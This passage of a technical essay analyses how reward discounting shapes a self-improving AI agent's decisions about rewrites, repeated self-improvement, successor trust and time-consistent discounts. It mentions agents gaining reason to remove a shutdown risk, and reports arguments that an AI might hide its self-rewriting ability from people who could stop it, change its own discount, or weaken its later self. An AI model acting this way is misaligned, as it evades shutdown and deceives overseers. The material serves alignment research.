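T < (1/ρ)·ln[(e^(ρD) − 1)/(e^(ρD/k) − 1)]

With γ = 0.99 per minute, the repair agent would stop work for up to 69 minutes to double its speed if each job took a minute at its current speed, 85 minutes if each took an hour, and about 305 minutes if each took ten hours. Rewarding the agent only for finished jobs therefore makes a steep discount less effective at restraining self-improvement.

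An agent may also be able to choose how long to spend on a speed-up. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how a program should divide its time between planning a computation and running it. To reach a fixed result soonest, the program should stop planning when another hour of planning would save only an hour of running time. Suppose a job would take 100 hours, and each hour of tuning adds 25% of the original speed. After 16 hours of tuning, the agent works five times as fast and finishes the job in 20 hours, for a total of 36. A 17th hour of tuning would save only 57 minutes of running time, so the agent should stop tuning after 16.

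### Waiting for a faster computer

A calculation about buying computers leads to the same inequality. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* when researchers with a fixed budget should delay a long computation and buy a faster machine later. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so if the researchers wait s months before buying, a job that would take N months on today's machine finishes s + N·2^(−s/18) months from now.

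A job that would take N months if started now finishes sooner after a wait of s months if s is less than N(1 − 2^(−s/18)). This is the single-job rule with s in place of T and 2^(s/18) in place of k. Because the speed-up depends on the length of the wait, waiting helps only if the job would take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26, months. For such a job, the best wait is 26·ln(N/26) months. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, researchers with a 41.2-month job should wait a year. The computation then takes 26 months, and they finish 3.25 months earlier than if they had started at once.

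Unlike the waiting researchers, who do no work on the hardware, a self-improving agent has to produce its own speed-up. The gain from waiting also depends on progress continuing. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation with a similar rate of progress and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If speeds stopped rising on the day the researchers decided to wait, they would finish a year later than if they had started immediately.

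For a steady stream of reward, the discount rate matters again. Suppose an agent can buy only one computer. It earns nothing until it buys, then earns reward forever in proportion to the computer's speed. Waiting s months multiplies the discounted value of that reward by 2^(s/18)·e^(−ρs). If the discount half-life is shorter than 18 months, the agent should buy immediately. If it is longer, every extra month of waiting raises the value, so the agent never buys. It can avoid waiting forever if it can start on a cheap machine and upgrade later.

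### A fixed lifetime and average reward

An agent that adds up its rewards without a discount over a remaining lifetime L should make the rewrite if k(L − T) exceeds L, that is, if T < L(1 − 1/k). This is the same limit as for the single job, with L in place of D. A doubling can take up to half the remaining time, or 50 years for an agent with a century left and 30 minutes for one with an hour left. The longest worthwhile rewrite therefore gets shorter as the agent's end approaches. With a constant discount rate and no fixed end, the limit stays the same over time.

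Hutter also discusses a discount that weights reward at step t of the run by 1/t², which makes an agent more farsighted as it ages. By the same arithmetic as before, such an agent would stop to double its speed if doing so took no longer than it had already been running. A year into the run, for example, it would stop for up to a year.

An agent that maximizes long-run average reward accepts any finite delay for any lasting gain, because a finite stop doesn't lower the average over an endless run. It would stop for a thousand years to work 1% faster afterwards. It would also be indifferent to a year-long rewrite that changed nothing. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed version of the target theorem that lets the machine rewrite itself if it proves that the change does no harm. Under average reward, this version would permit the useless year-long rewrite.

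A discounted objective approaches average reward as γ approaches 1. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses this to treat an average-reward problem as a discounted one, multiplying the discounted value by 1 − γ to make it comparable to the average reward. However, γ may have to be extremely close to 1 before a discounting agent makes the same choice about a particular rewrite as an average-reward agent. An agent with one-minute steps will accept a year's stop for a 1% gain only if its γ is above about 0.99999998, which means a half-life of more than about 70 years.

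### What it costs to decide

So far we have assumed that the agent knows both k and T. In practice it first has to find a rewrite and estimate the rewrite's effect, which also takes working time. Suppose the repair agent thinks a search has a 10% chance of finding the rewrite that doubles its speed and takes 10 minutes to install. The search is then worth at most 7.7 minutes of its time. If the chance were 50%, the search would be worth up to 34 minutes.

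Russell and Wefald developed a general way to value this kind of thinking. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the value of a computation is the improvement in its decision that the agent expects from doing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus what the agent loses by doing all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two reasons not to compute: the loss from the time spent outweighs the gain, or the result cannot make a difference. For example, if the repair agent already knows that a 10-minute rewrite will make it between two and five times as fast, measuring the gain more precisely can't change its decision.

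*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that when each computation has a fixed cost, the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by that cost. If knowing for certain whether a rewrite works would be worth 30 tickets, and each test costs one ticket, the agent should run at most 30 tests on average. A single decision can take more if the evidence stays evenly balanced.

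A simpler method is to check whether the next computation alone would be worth the time it takes. Hay and colleagues point out that this method tends to stop computing too early, since one result is often not enough to change a decision. For instance, ten failed tests would be enough to reject a promising rewrite, but one may not be.

They also derive an upper limit on testing for a case that fits an agent trying out new code. Suppose the current code repairs 90% of tickets, and the new code's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each test shows one success or failure and reduces the agent's reward by c, on a scale where a successful repair is worth 1. The best policy then runs at most 0.9 × 0.1/c − 3 tests. If each test delays all later work by a minute, c is very roughly 0.01 with γ = 0.99, which gives a limit of about 6 tests, and 0.001 with γ = 0.999, which gives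 a limit of about 87. A steep discount therefore discourages careful testing as well as long rewrites.

Deciding what to compute also takes time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that this decision is often harder than the original problem. They propose that designers look for the program that performs best on the available hardware, rather than expecting the agent to optimise every step of its thinking. Horvitz and Breese allow a fixed amount of time for choosing how to divide the rest, and show that this amount can be small when the agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula. The rule T < ln k / ρ is just as quick to apply, so most of the time goes into estimating k and T.

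Urgency can sharply reduce the net value of computing. Horvitz and Breese subtract a penalty for each second of delay instead of discounting. In one of their examples, an answer's value rises towards 1 as the program computes, and the penalty is 0.04 per second. The program should stop after 9.2 seconds, when the net value peaks at 0.23. Doubling the penalty reduces the best stopping time to 2.2 seconds and the peak net value to 0.02.

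### Searching for the fastest provable program

A designer could avoid estimating the gain by giving a fixed share of computing time to the search for faster code. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm of this kind. It starts from a program that solves the problem, or from a formal specification, and runs three processes at once:

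- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably give the same results within a provable time limit.
- Another, also with 10%, calculates those time limits for the case at hand.
- The third, with the remaining 80%, runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit, and restarts with a larger allowance of steps if it hasn't finished.

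Hutter proves that the total time is at most five times the provable time limit of any such program, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to compute that limit, plus another constant. In his matrix multiplication example, the standard method takes about n³ steps for n×n matrices, and a known alternative takes about n^2.81. If a provable method taking n² log n steps exists, Hutter's algorithm would come within a factor of five of it on large enough matrices, even though nobody has found that method yet.

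The constants make this impractical. The bound on the final constant doubles with each bit added to the proof. For a 100-bit proof, it exceeds 10³² steps, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ years at a billion steps per second. Hutter calls the bounds tremendous. The constants don't depend on the input, so they matter little in a theory of how running time grows with the size of the problem, but they delay a discounting agent's first reward.

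The fixed split also keeps taking time away from repairs. If the repair agent permanently spent 20% of its time on such a search, it would earn reward at 80% of its usual rate until it found a doubling and at 160% afterwards. This beats steady work only if the doubling arrives within two half-lives, or 138 minutes.

Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, objects that Hutter's proof searcher can never improve itself and so keeps its slowdowns, typically far more than a factor of 10^1000. A Gödel machine could remove them if it found a proof that doing so was worthwhile. Schmidhuber also imagines starting a Gödel machine with AIXI(t,l), another of Hutter's designs, which goes through a huge number of proofs before its first action. If the task is merely to press a lever repeatedly for reward, a short proof can show that the machine should stop this preparation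 and start pressing.

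## Working out when repeated self-improvement stops

An agent that can keep rewriting itself has to decide when to stop. That decision depends on the discount rate and on whether improvement gets harder or easier as the agent becomes more capable, since each improvement may change how quickly the next one comes.

Let c be the repair agent's capability, measured as its reward rate while it works. At any moment the agent can work, which earns c per unit of time, or improve itself, which earns nothing and raises c according to

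dc/dt = g·c^φ

The constant g is the growth rate when c is 1. The returns exponent φ measures how strongly present capability helps further improvement. Each year, capability rises by the same amount if φ is 0, by the same percentage if φ is 1, and by an increasing percentage if φ is above 1. In the examples below, time is measured in years, the agent starts at c = 1, and it discounts by outside time at rate ρ. Unless a source is named, the results follow from these assumptions by calculus.

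### When to go back to work

Suppose the agent has reached capability c and considers putting off work for a short extra time dt. It loses c·dt of reward. In return its capability is permanently higher by g·c^φ·dt, and each permanent unit of reward rate is worth 1/ρ. Waiting therefore pays if g·c^φ/ρ is greater than c, which means

g·c^(φ−1) > ρ

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of capability. By this test, the agent should keep improving itself as long as its capability grows faster than the discount reduces the weight of reward. The rule for a single rewrite, T < ln k / ρ, is the same comparison, because ln k / T is the average growth rate over the rewrite.

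### Diminishing returns

If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the agent becomes more capable, until it equals ρ. The agent then stops improving, at a capability of

c* = (g/ρ)^(1/(1−φ))

With φ = 0.5 and g = 1, capability after t years of improvement is (1 + t/2)². An agent with ρ = 0.1, a discounting half-life of about seven years, stops improving after 18 years, at a capability of 100. The discounted value of this plan is 165, compared with 10 for starting work at once. With ρ = 0.5, a half-life of about 17 months, the agent stops after two years, at a capability of 4, and the value is 2.9 instead of 2. If ρ is 1 or more, the agent never starts improving itself.

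As with a single rewrite, dividing each day between working and improving does no better, so the best plan is to improve full-time up to c* and then work full-time.

| φ | Capability at which it stops, ρ = 0.1 | Years spent improving | Capability at which it stops, ρ = 0.5 | Years spent improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 45 | 32 | 5 |
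| 0.9 | 10 billion | 90 | 1,024 | 10 |

Every entry is finite, but the capabilities are far more sensitive to φ than the times are. A designer who believed that φ was 0.5 might choose ρ = 0.1 to stop the agent at a capability of 100. If φ were really 0.9, the agent would stop at ten billion. Errors in the discount rate also matter more as φ rises. Halving ρ multiplies the final capability by 4 when φ is 0.5, and by 1,024 when φ is 0.9.

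A constant risk of shutdown adds to ρ here too. With φ = 0.5, a time preference of 0.1 and a shutdown risk of 0.1 a year, the agent stops improving itself at 25, after eight years. If it removed the risk, it would have a reason to continue to 100.

### Constant percentage growth

If φ is 1, the growth rate stays at g however capable the agent becomes. Starting work after t years of improvement is worth e^((g−ρ)t)/ρ. If g is below ρ, this value falls with every year of delay, so the agent never starts improving. This happens when the discount's half-life is shorter than the time the agent needs to double its capability.

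If g is above ρ, every postponement raises the value. With g = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, starting work now is worth 10, starting in ten years 27, in fifty years 1,484, and in a century about 220,000. No starting date is best, and an agent that always chooses a later one never gets any reward. In Hutter's example of the agent that waits forever for a single reward, a discount ended the waiting because the reward could never exceed 1. A discount doesn't end the waiting here, because the reward grows faster than the discount shrinks it.

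*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar case in which an agent owns a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent with an infinite horizon maintains the reservoir forever and never collects the utility, so it ends up worse off than if it had never owned the reservoir. Discounting would stop this only if γ were below 0.5 per step, because at any higher value the doubled reservoir is worth more than the present one.

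The repair agent could earn some reward by splitting its time between repairs and self-improvement. If it spent half of each day improving itself, its capability would grow by 10% a year, which exactly offsets the discount. Every year would add the same amount to its discounted total, so the total would be infinite. But the total would also be infinite if the agent did repairs for only one minute a year and improved itself the rest of the time, so the objective doesn't rank the useful agent above the nearly useless one.

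If the agent knows when its run will end, it again has a best plan, though perhaps not one the designer would want. With g = 0.2, ρ = 0.1 and a run of exactly 100 years, the best plan is to spend the first 93 years improving itself and the last seven working.

People arguing informally online about the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, arrived at the same condition. A maximiser can always expect more paperclips in the long run if it first develops better ways to gather resources, so it may never make any. One proposed remedy was exponential discounting, but the reply was that a discount only changes how fast resources must grow to make waiting worthwhile, so the outcome still depends on facts about the world. Both points hold in this model, where discounting works if g is below ρ and fails if g is above ρ.

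Economists meet the same condition when they rank growth plans by the discounted sum of utility from consumption. If utility is proportional to consumption, and consumption grows at a steady rate g, the sum is finite only if the discount rate ρ is greater than g. Growth models usually assume that extra consumption adds less utility as people get richer. If utility is proportional to consumption to the power 1−σ, with σ between 0 and 1, ρ only has to exceed (1−σ)g.

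A designer can use the same idea by making reward grow more slowly than output. Suppose the repair agent can increase its ticket rate by 15% a year and has ρ = 0.1. If its reward is proportional to that rate, it keeps postponing work forever. If its reward is proportional to the square root of the rate, the reward grows by only 7.5% a year, so the agent starts work immediately.

### Growth that speeds up

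If φ is above 1, the model's capability reaches infinity in finite time. With φ = 1.5 and g = 1, capability is 1/(1 − t/2)², which passes every finite level within two years. With ρ = 0.1, a reward two years away has a weight of 0.82. With ρ = 5, which halves the weight every 51 days, the same reward has a weight of about 1/22,000. Both weights are fixed and positive, while capability grows without limit. At any finite discount rate, the agent can therefore make the discounted value as large as it likes by improving until just before the two-year mark.

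The marginal test is unreliable here because it checks only one small step ahead. With ρ = 5, the agent's initial growth rate of 100% a year is far below the discount rate, so another day of improvement lowers the value, and an agent using this test would never start improving. Starting work at once is worth 0.2, while starting after 1.6 years, when capability has reached 25, is worth only 0.0017. After that, growth exceeds the discount rate and the value rises, passing 0.2 again about five days before the two-year mark, at a capability of about 20,500. An agent that compares whole plans would therefore choose to improve. A designer who tested this discount on the first agent could wrongly conclude that it also restrained the second.

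Discounting can fail to stop repeated self-improvement even if capability stays finite, as everyone expects it to in a real system. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. His simplest example is dc/dt = c·ln c. Its percentage growth rate is ln c, which itself grows exponentially and so eventually exceeds any fixed discount rate ρ. An agent that looked far enough ahead would keep postponing work forever under this growth law too.

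Ord also argues that a real feedback loop runs in rounds, and that no agent can fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time unless the rounds become arbitrarily short. He illustrates this with a model by Solomonoff, in which each time automated researchers double computer speed, they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

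If instead no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips, growth settles at one doubling a month. The model then becomes the φ = 1 case with g of about 8.3 a year. The agent would still postpone work forever unless its half-life were shorter than a month.

### Capping the reward

A cap of M on the reward rate keeps the discounted value at or below M/ρ, whatever φ is. Capability above M earns no extra reward, so the agent should stop improving when it reaches M, if not before.

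The agent still has reason to improve below the cap. With φ = 1, g = 0.2, ρ = 0.1 and a cap of 1,000, it improves for 34.5 years and then works, for a value of 316 instead of the 10 it would get by working from the start. With φ = 1.5 and g = 1, it reaches the cap after 1.94 years, for a value of about 8,240. With φ = 0.5 and g = 1, it stops improving at 100, so the cap has no effect.

With a cap, a steep discount can again stop the agent from improving itself when φ is above 1. With φ = 1.5 and ρ = 5, improving up to the cap of 1,000 is worth 0.012, compared with 0.2 for starting work at once, so the agent doesn't improve. The two plans are worth the same when ρ is about 3.6, a half-life of 71 days. The single-rewrite rule gives this threshold if the whole climb to the cap is treated as one rewrite that takes 1.94 years and multiplies the reward rate by 1,000.

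However, an agent that already earns the maximum reward may still have reason to improve itself, because an improvement can protect its future reward. Suppose it faces a 1% annual risk of an outage that would end its work for good, and that a further improvement would remove this risk. With ρ = 0.1, the improvement raises the value of continued work by 10%, so the agent would stop work for up to about ten months to make it.

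Capability may also have a natural ceiling. Ord lists several possible sources, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. He models the simplest kind of ceiling with a growth rate that falls linearly to zero as capability approaches a ceiling K. An agent whose initial growth rate is g then stops at K(1 − ρ/g), where ρ is the discount rate. It stops at half the ceiling if g is twice ρ, and at 90% of the ceiling if g is ten times ρ.

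### When improving costs no work

So far the agent has had to stop working in order to improve. If it can improve on spare servers while it closes tickets at full speed, improving takes no time away from its work. A steeper discount then lowers the value the agent places on further improvement, but never to zero. With φ = 0.5, g = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this agent never stops improving and its capability passes 2,600 after a century, whereas the agent that had to choose between working and improving stopped at a capability of 4.

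Most real cases probably lie somewhere between the two. If improving costs a fraction b of the agent's output, the condition for continuing becomes

g·c^(φ−1) > bρ

The discount then deters improvement only as much as a rate of bρ would if the agent had to stop work entirely to improve. With b = 0.1, the agent in the last example stops at 400 instead of 4. A designer who relies on a discount to limit self-improvement therefore needs to know how much work the agent gives up while it improves. The agent can weaken that limit, without changing the discount, by finding ways to improve that take less time away from its work.

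Online discussions of the paperclip maximiser draw the same distinction. If an AI can use its power to gain more power and make paperclips at the same time, both can grow exponentially under a discounted objective. A discount offers some safety if the AI must choose between gaining power and making paperclips, and its power grows more slowly than the discount rate.

An agent's work may also pay for its improvements. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys the computing power and data that make the next AI more capable. They note that this loop can operate within a single company without visibly affecting the wider economy. A repair agent whose fees paid for more servers would become more capable by closing tickets, so making it value immediate reward would not slow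 its growth.

### Trusting a successor to act

When φ is 1 and g is above ρ, the agent fails because waiting increases the payoff. An agent can put off its task forever even when waiting gains it nothing. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

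The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so waiting seems fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the agent in their formal model departs from its default action only if it has a proof that the alternative has at least as much expected utility. Suppose it wants to create a successor that also acts on proofs. To show that this is safe, it must accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the agent has to prove within that system that whatever the system proves is true. Gödel's and Löb's theorems show that a system that can establish this for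 all its proofs is inconsistent.

An agent given this trust as an axiom can therefore justify never pressing the button. Without the axiom, an agent that uses standard set theory alone can't justify even obviously safe rewrites in this way. Fallenstein and Soares call this second problem the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle helps in the button example, because the agent can't prove that waiting is safe and so presses the button.

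One partial solution is a stack of formal systems, each of which trusts the one below it, but an agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven rewrites before it reaches the bottom. A more promising solution is an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next on a limited class of claims. These are claims that a checkable condition holds for every time t, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". The claim that the button will eventually be pressed is outside this class, because no finite amount of waiting can prove it false.

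Fallenstein and Soares use discounting to bring the agent's objective into this class. When utility per step is between 0 and 1, discounting limits how much distant events can matter. The agent can therefore compare finite stretches of the future, each with a known margin for what comes later, instead of comparing two infinite futures. This allows it to justify an indefinite series of rewrites.

The limit on what each system trusts matters because of a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, reported in Yudkowsky (2013). If each system in an endless sequence proves the next one sound without restriction, the systems hold true only in nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Such a system can prove that the button gets pressed at some step even though it isn't pressed at any ordinary step.

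The paradox also affects agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult an idealised device for predicting programs, including programs that consult the device. The device must assign probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed, yet it is still consistent that no agent ever presses it.

Discounting removes the original paradox. Let a press be worth 1 when it happens. Without a discount, the value of the agent's position is the larger of 1, for pressing now, and the value of its position at the next step. If every position is worth 1, this condition holds at every step, and the agent is indifferent between pressing and waiting. With a discount factor γ below 1, waiting is worth at most γ, so the agent should press now.

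With a discounting half-life of one year and a decision every minute, waiting one more minute reduces the payoff by only about 1.3 parts in a million. An agent whose estimates were off by one part in 100,000 could mistake waiting for the better choice every time, never press the button, and lose the entire payoff.

The paradox also returns if the payoff grows fast enough. Suppose pressing the button is worth k times as much at each later step, and kγ is greater than 1. The agent then has a positive reason to leave the press to a successor, and so does every successor. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this case by assuming that utility per step can't exceed 1, so their solution needs a reward cap as well as a discount.

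### What returns AI research seems to have

The value of φ for a real system depends partly on how one measures capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. Steady progress would therefore suggest a φ of 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the more basic scale. For a particular agent, the objective determines which measure to use, because the capability that affects its decision is its reward rate. Published estimates mostly concern algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level.

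Many of these estimates start from a growth model that Jones published in 1995. As Ord explains it, if A is the stock of knowledge and L is the number of researchers, then

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive because the easier ideas tend to be found first. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1−β, so returns diminish.

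Suppose instead that AI does the research and that A is its efficiency. Research labour is then computing power multiplied by A, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. For example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, automating the research raises the exponent from 0.5 to 1.2. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't rule out accelerating growth.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI's contribution to research is already strong enough for this. Growth accelerates by itself, with human labour and computing power held fixed, if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

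- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so they take this to be 1.
- **The gain in research effort from more capable AI.** They have almost no direct evidence for this.
- **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** They estimate this as 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

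The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

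These figures give a product of about 0.56, which suggests a φ below 1. But the result depends heavily on the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% figure. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research may be lower than 1.

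Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Even if the product is 0.56, φ could be close to 1. When the return to research is 1, φ is 1 − 0.44β, which is 0.56 if β is 1 but 0.91 if β is 0.2. If reward rose in proportion to efficiency, an agent with g = 1 and ρ = 0.1 would stop at a capability of about 190 with β at 1, and above 200 billion with β at 0.2. We therefore learn little about the capability at which an agent would stop from an estimate that φ is below 1.

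In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, that reaches a singularity within six years. It assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's present contribution is enough, so both results can be right. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if task automation advances quickly enough, while Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways in which the acceleration could fade.

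AI may be able to improve only part of the training process. If half the computing cost comes from a part it can't improve, perfecting everything else will at most double overall efficiency. Some algorithms are also already near their limits. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms may give their full benefit only in larger training runs. In each case, φ could be above 1 for a while and then fall.

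Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills that AI research needs from the broader skills that most economic work needs. An AI might quickly get better at optimising training code, where it can easily check its results, without improving much at less well-defined tasks. The repair agent would then have less reason to improve itself than estimates from AI research suggest, because faster progress in algorithms might not help it close more tickets.

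Ord warns against predicting the eventual outcome from the returns at any one time, since later returns may be higher or lower. He thinks growth could plausibly start at a steady rate set by human researchers, accelerate as AI shortened each round of improvement, settle at a much faster steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. An agent with a discount rate between the two steady growth rates would fail the marginal test at the start and pass it later. Whether it began improving itself at all would depend on how far ahead it planned, how long the slow phase lasted, and how high it expected the plateau to be.

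## Choosing a discount that the agent will keep when it rewrites itself

A plan to improve for 18 years and then work is useful only if the agent carries it out. With an exponential discount, the agent still prefers the plan in later years. With most other discounts, its preferences shift as time passes, and an agent that can rewrite itself may then have a reason to change its discount.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

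Suppose the repair agent gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+t), always counting from the present. At step 10 it can close a ticket, which earns 1 unit at once, or install an improvement, which earns 1.5 units at step 12. At step 0, the ticket is worth 1/11, or 0.091, and the improvement is worth 1.5/13, or 0.115, so the agent plans to install the improvement. At step 10, the ticket is worth 1 and the improvement only 0.5, so the agent closes the ticket instead, even though it has learned nothing new. The two options are worth the same at step 7, and after that the agent prefers the ticket.

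This discount is time-inconsistent. Under an exponential discount, the improvement is better if 1.5γ² > 1, or γ > 0.816, and the answer is the same at every step. People often behave like the inconsistent agent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

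An agent that doesn't foresee the reversal may keep planning improvements that it never makes. An agent that expects the reversal has a reason, at step 0, to schedule the installation so that its later self can't cancel it, or to rewrite its discount. Either would be worth up to 0.024 units of immediate reward, the difference between the two values at step 0.

### Which discounts are consistent

Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight depends only on the delay from the present, exponential discounting is the only kind that guarantees consistency. For the agent to keep its plans, the weights it gives future rewards one step later must be a constant multiple of the weights it gives them now. Each extra step of delay must then multiply the weight by the same number, γ.

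Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, extend this to discounts that change with the agent's age. They prove that a discount is consistent exactly when the agent's weights on future rewards at any later step are a positive multiple of the weights it gave those rewards at the start. If the ratio between the weights on two dates ever changed, then for some pairs of rewards on those dates, the agent would reverse its earlier choice.

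A designer can therefore choose any list of weights for future dates, provided the agent keeps using it. Hutter's discount of 1/t², where t is the agent's age when the reward arrives, is consistent for this reason. So is a fixed lifetime, which weights all rewards equally up to a set date and ignores later ones. A horizon that always covers the next H steps is inconsistent, because its end date moves one step later with each step the agent takes.

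Lattimore and Hutter show that a moving horizon can leave an agent with no reward at all. In their example, the agent counts only rewards at the present step and the next. It can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. At every step the agent prefers to wait one more, so it never collects. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare there because most strategic games don't reward players in this way.

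Small inconsistencies in the discount do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, measured by the agent's first set of weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights over time, plus a small allowance for the distant future. Suppose γ is 0.99, no reward exceeds 1, and the agent can look only a fixed number of steps ahead. By their formula, the loss is at most about 23 units out of a possible 63 if it looks 100 steps ahead, and at most about 0.004 out of 100 if it looks 1,000 steps ahead.

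The hyperbolic discount that comes from an uncertain risk of being stopped can also be consistent. If the mean hazard is h, a reward at minute t has weight 1/(1+ht) at the start. An agent that has survived s minutes should conclude that the risk is probably lower than it first thought. Its weight for the same reward becomes (1+hs)/(1+ht), which is the original weight multiplied by 1+hs. Inconsistency arises only if the program restarts the formula at every step without updating its estimate of the risk.

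An agent with an inconsistent discount can still plan around it by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take 4 units of reward now, or take 1 unit now and leave the next choice to its later self. The later self can take 3 units at the second step, or 1 unit then and 3 more at the third. The agent's present weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so waiting until the third step is worth 9 in total, while taking 4 units now is worth 8. But the later self, using its own weights, will take the 3 units at the second step, which makes the total worth only 5 to the present self. The agent should therefore take the 4 units now.

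Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always a stable set of choices, meaning one where no single self would gain by changing its own choice. But there may be more than one such set, with different payoffs, which they see as a further reason to choose a consistent discount.

### Would a rational AI stay inconsistent?

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) warn against assuming that a rational AI will have time-consistent preferences. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and transitive and it picks the option it most prefers. The repair agent in the example meets this standard at both step 0 and step 10. Samuelson, who introduced the exponential model in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

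Miller and Yampolskiy add that an AI might take its preferences from people, who are often inconsistent, or acquire them through some unpredictable process. In the second case they think inconsistency is almost certain, because most discount functions are inconsistent. This step is weak, since a training process may tend to produce some functions more than others.

An agent that can borrow and lend money at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, whatever its other preferences. This helps the repair agent only if it can also borrow and lend its rewards at a fixed rate.

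The definition of rationality does support Miller and Yampolskiy's main claim that such an AI would not necessarily be irrational. But if the AI can rewrite itself freely, it has a reason to stop being inconsistent. They say it would replace 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of steps since the rewrite. If the repair agent makes this change at step 0, then at step 10 the ticket has weight 1/11 and the improvement's payoff has weight 1/13, just as they did at the start. The new discount meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so the agent has no reason to revise it again.

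The rewritten agent grows steadily more patient, though, which may not suit a designer who chose 1/(1+t) to keep it focused on immediate work. Under the original discount, the agent would never delay an immediate reward by more than a tenth of a step to make it 10% larger. A thousand steps after the rewrite, the rewritten agent would wait 100 steps for the same gain.

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an AI might not make the change, at least at first:

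- Its designers may have blocked changes to its utility function.
- It may dislike changing its preferences.
- It may be able to bind its later self in some other way.
- It may want to hide its ability to rewrite itself while people can still stop it.
- Even a few nanoseconds of delay may cost it resources, because the expansion of the universe is carrying them out of reach.
- It may lack a reliable measure of elapsed time, since clocks run at different rates near a black hole or at high speed.

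Hiding the ability and avoiding a short delay only postpone the change. The first and third reasons matter more to a designer, because an agent that can't change its discount still has a reason to control its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce the later self's intelligence, resources or information, so that the later self would find it safer to follow the old plan. Locking in an inconsistent discount could therefore lead the agent to damage itself. They advise designers who can choose an AI's utility function to choose a consistent one.

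### Why an optimal agent keeps its discount

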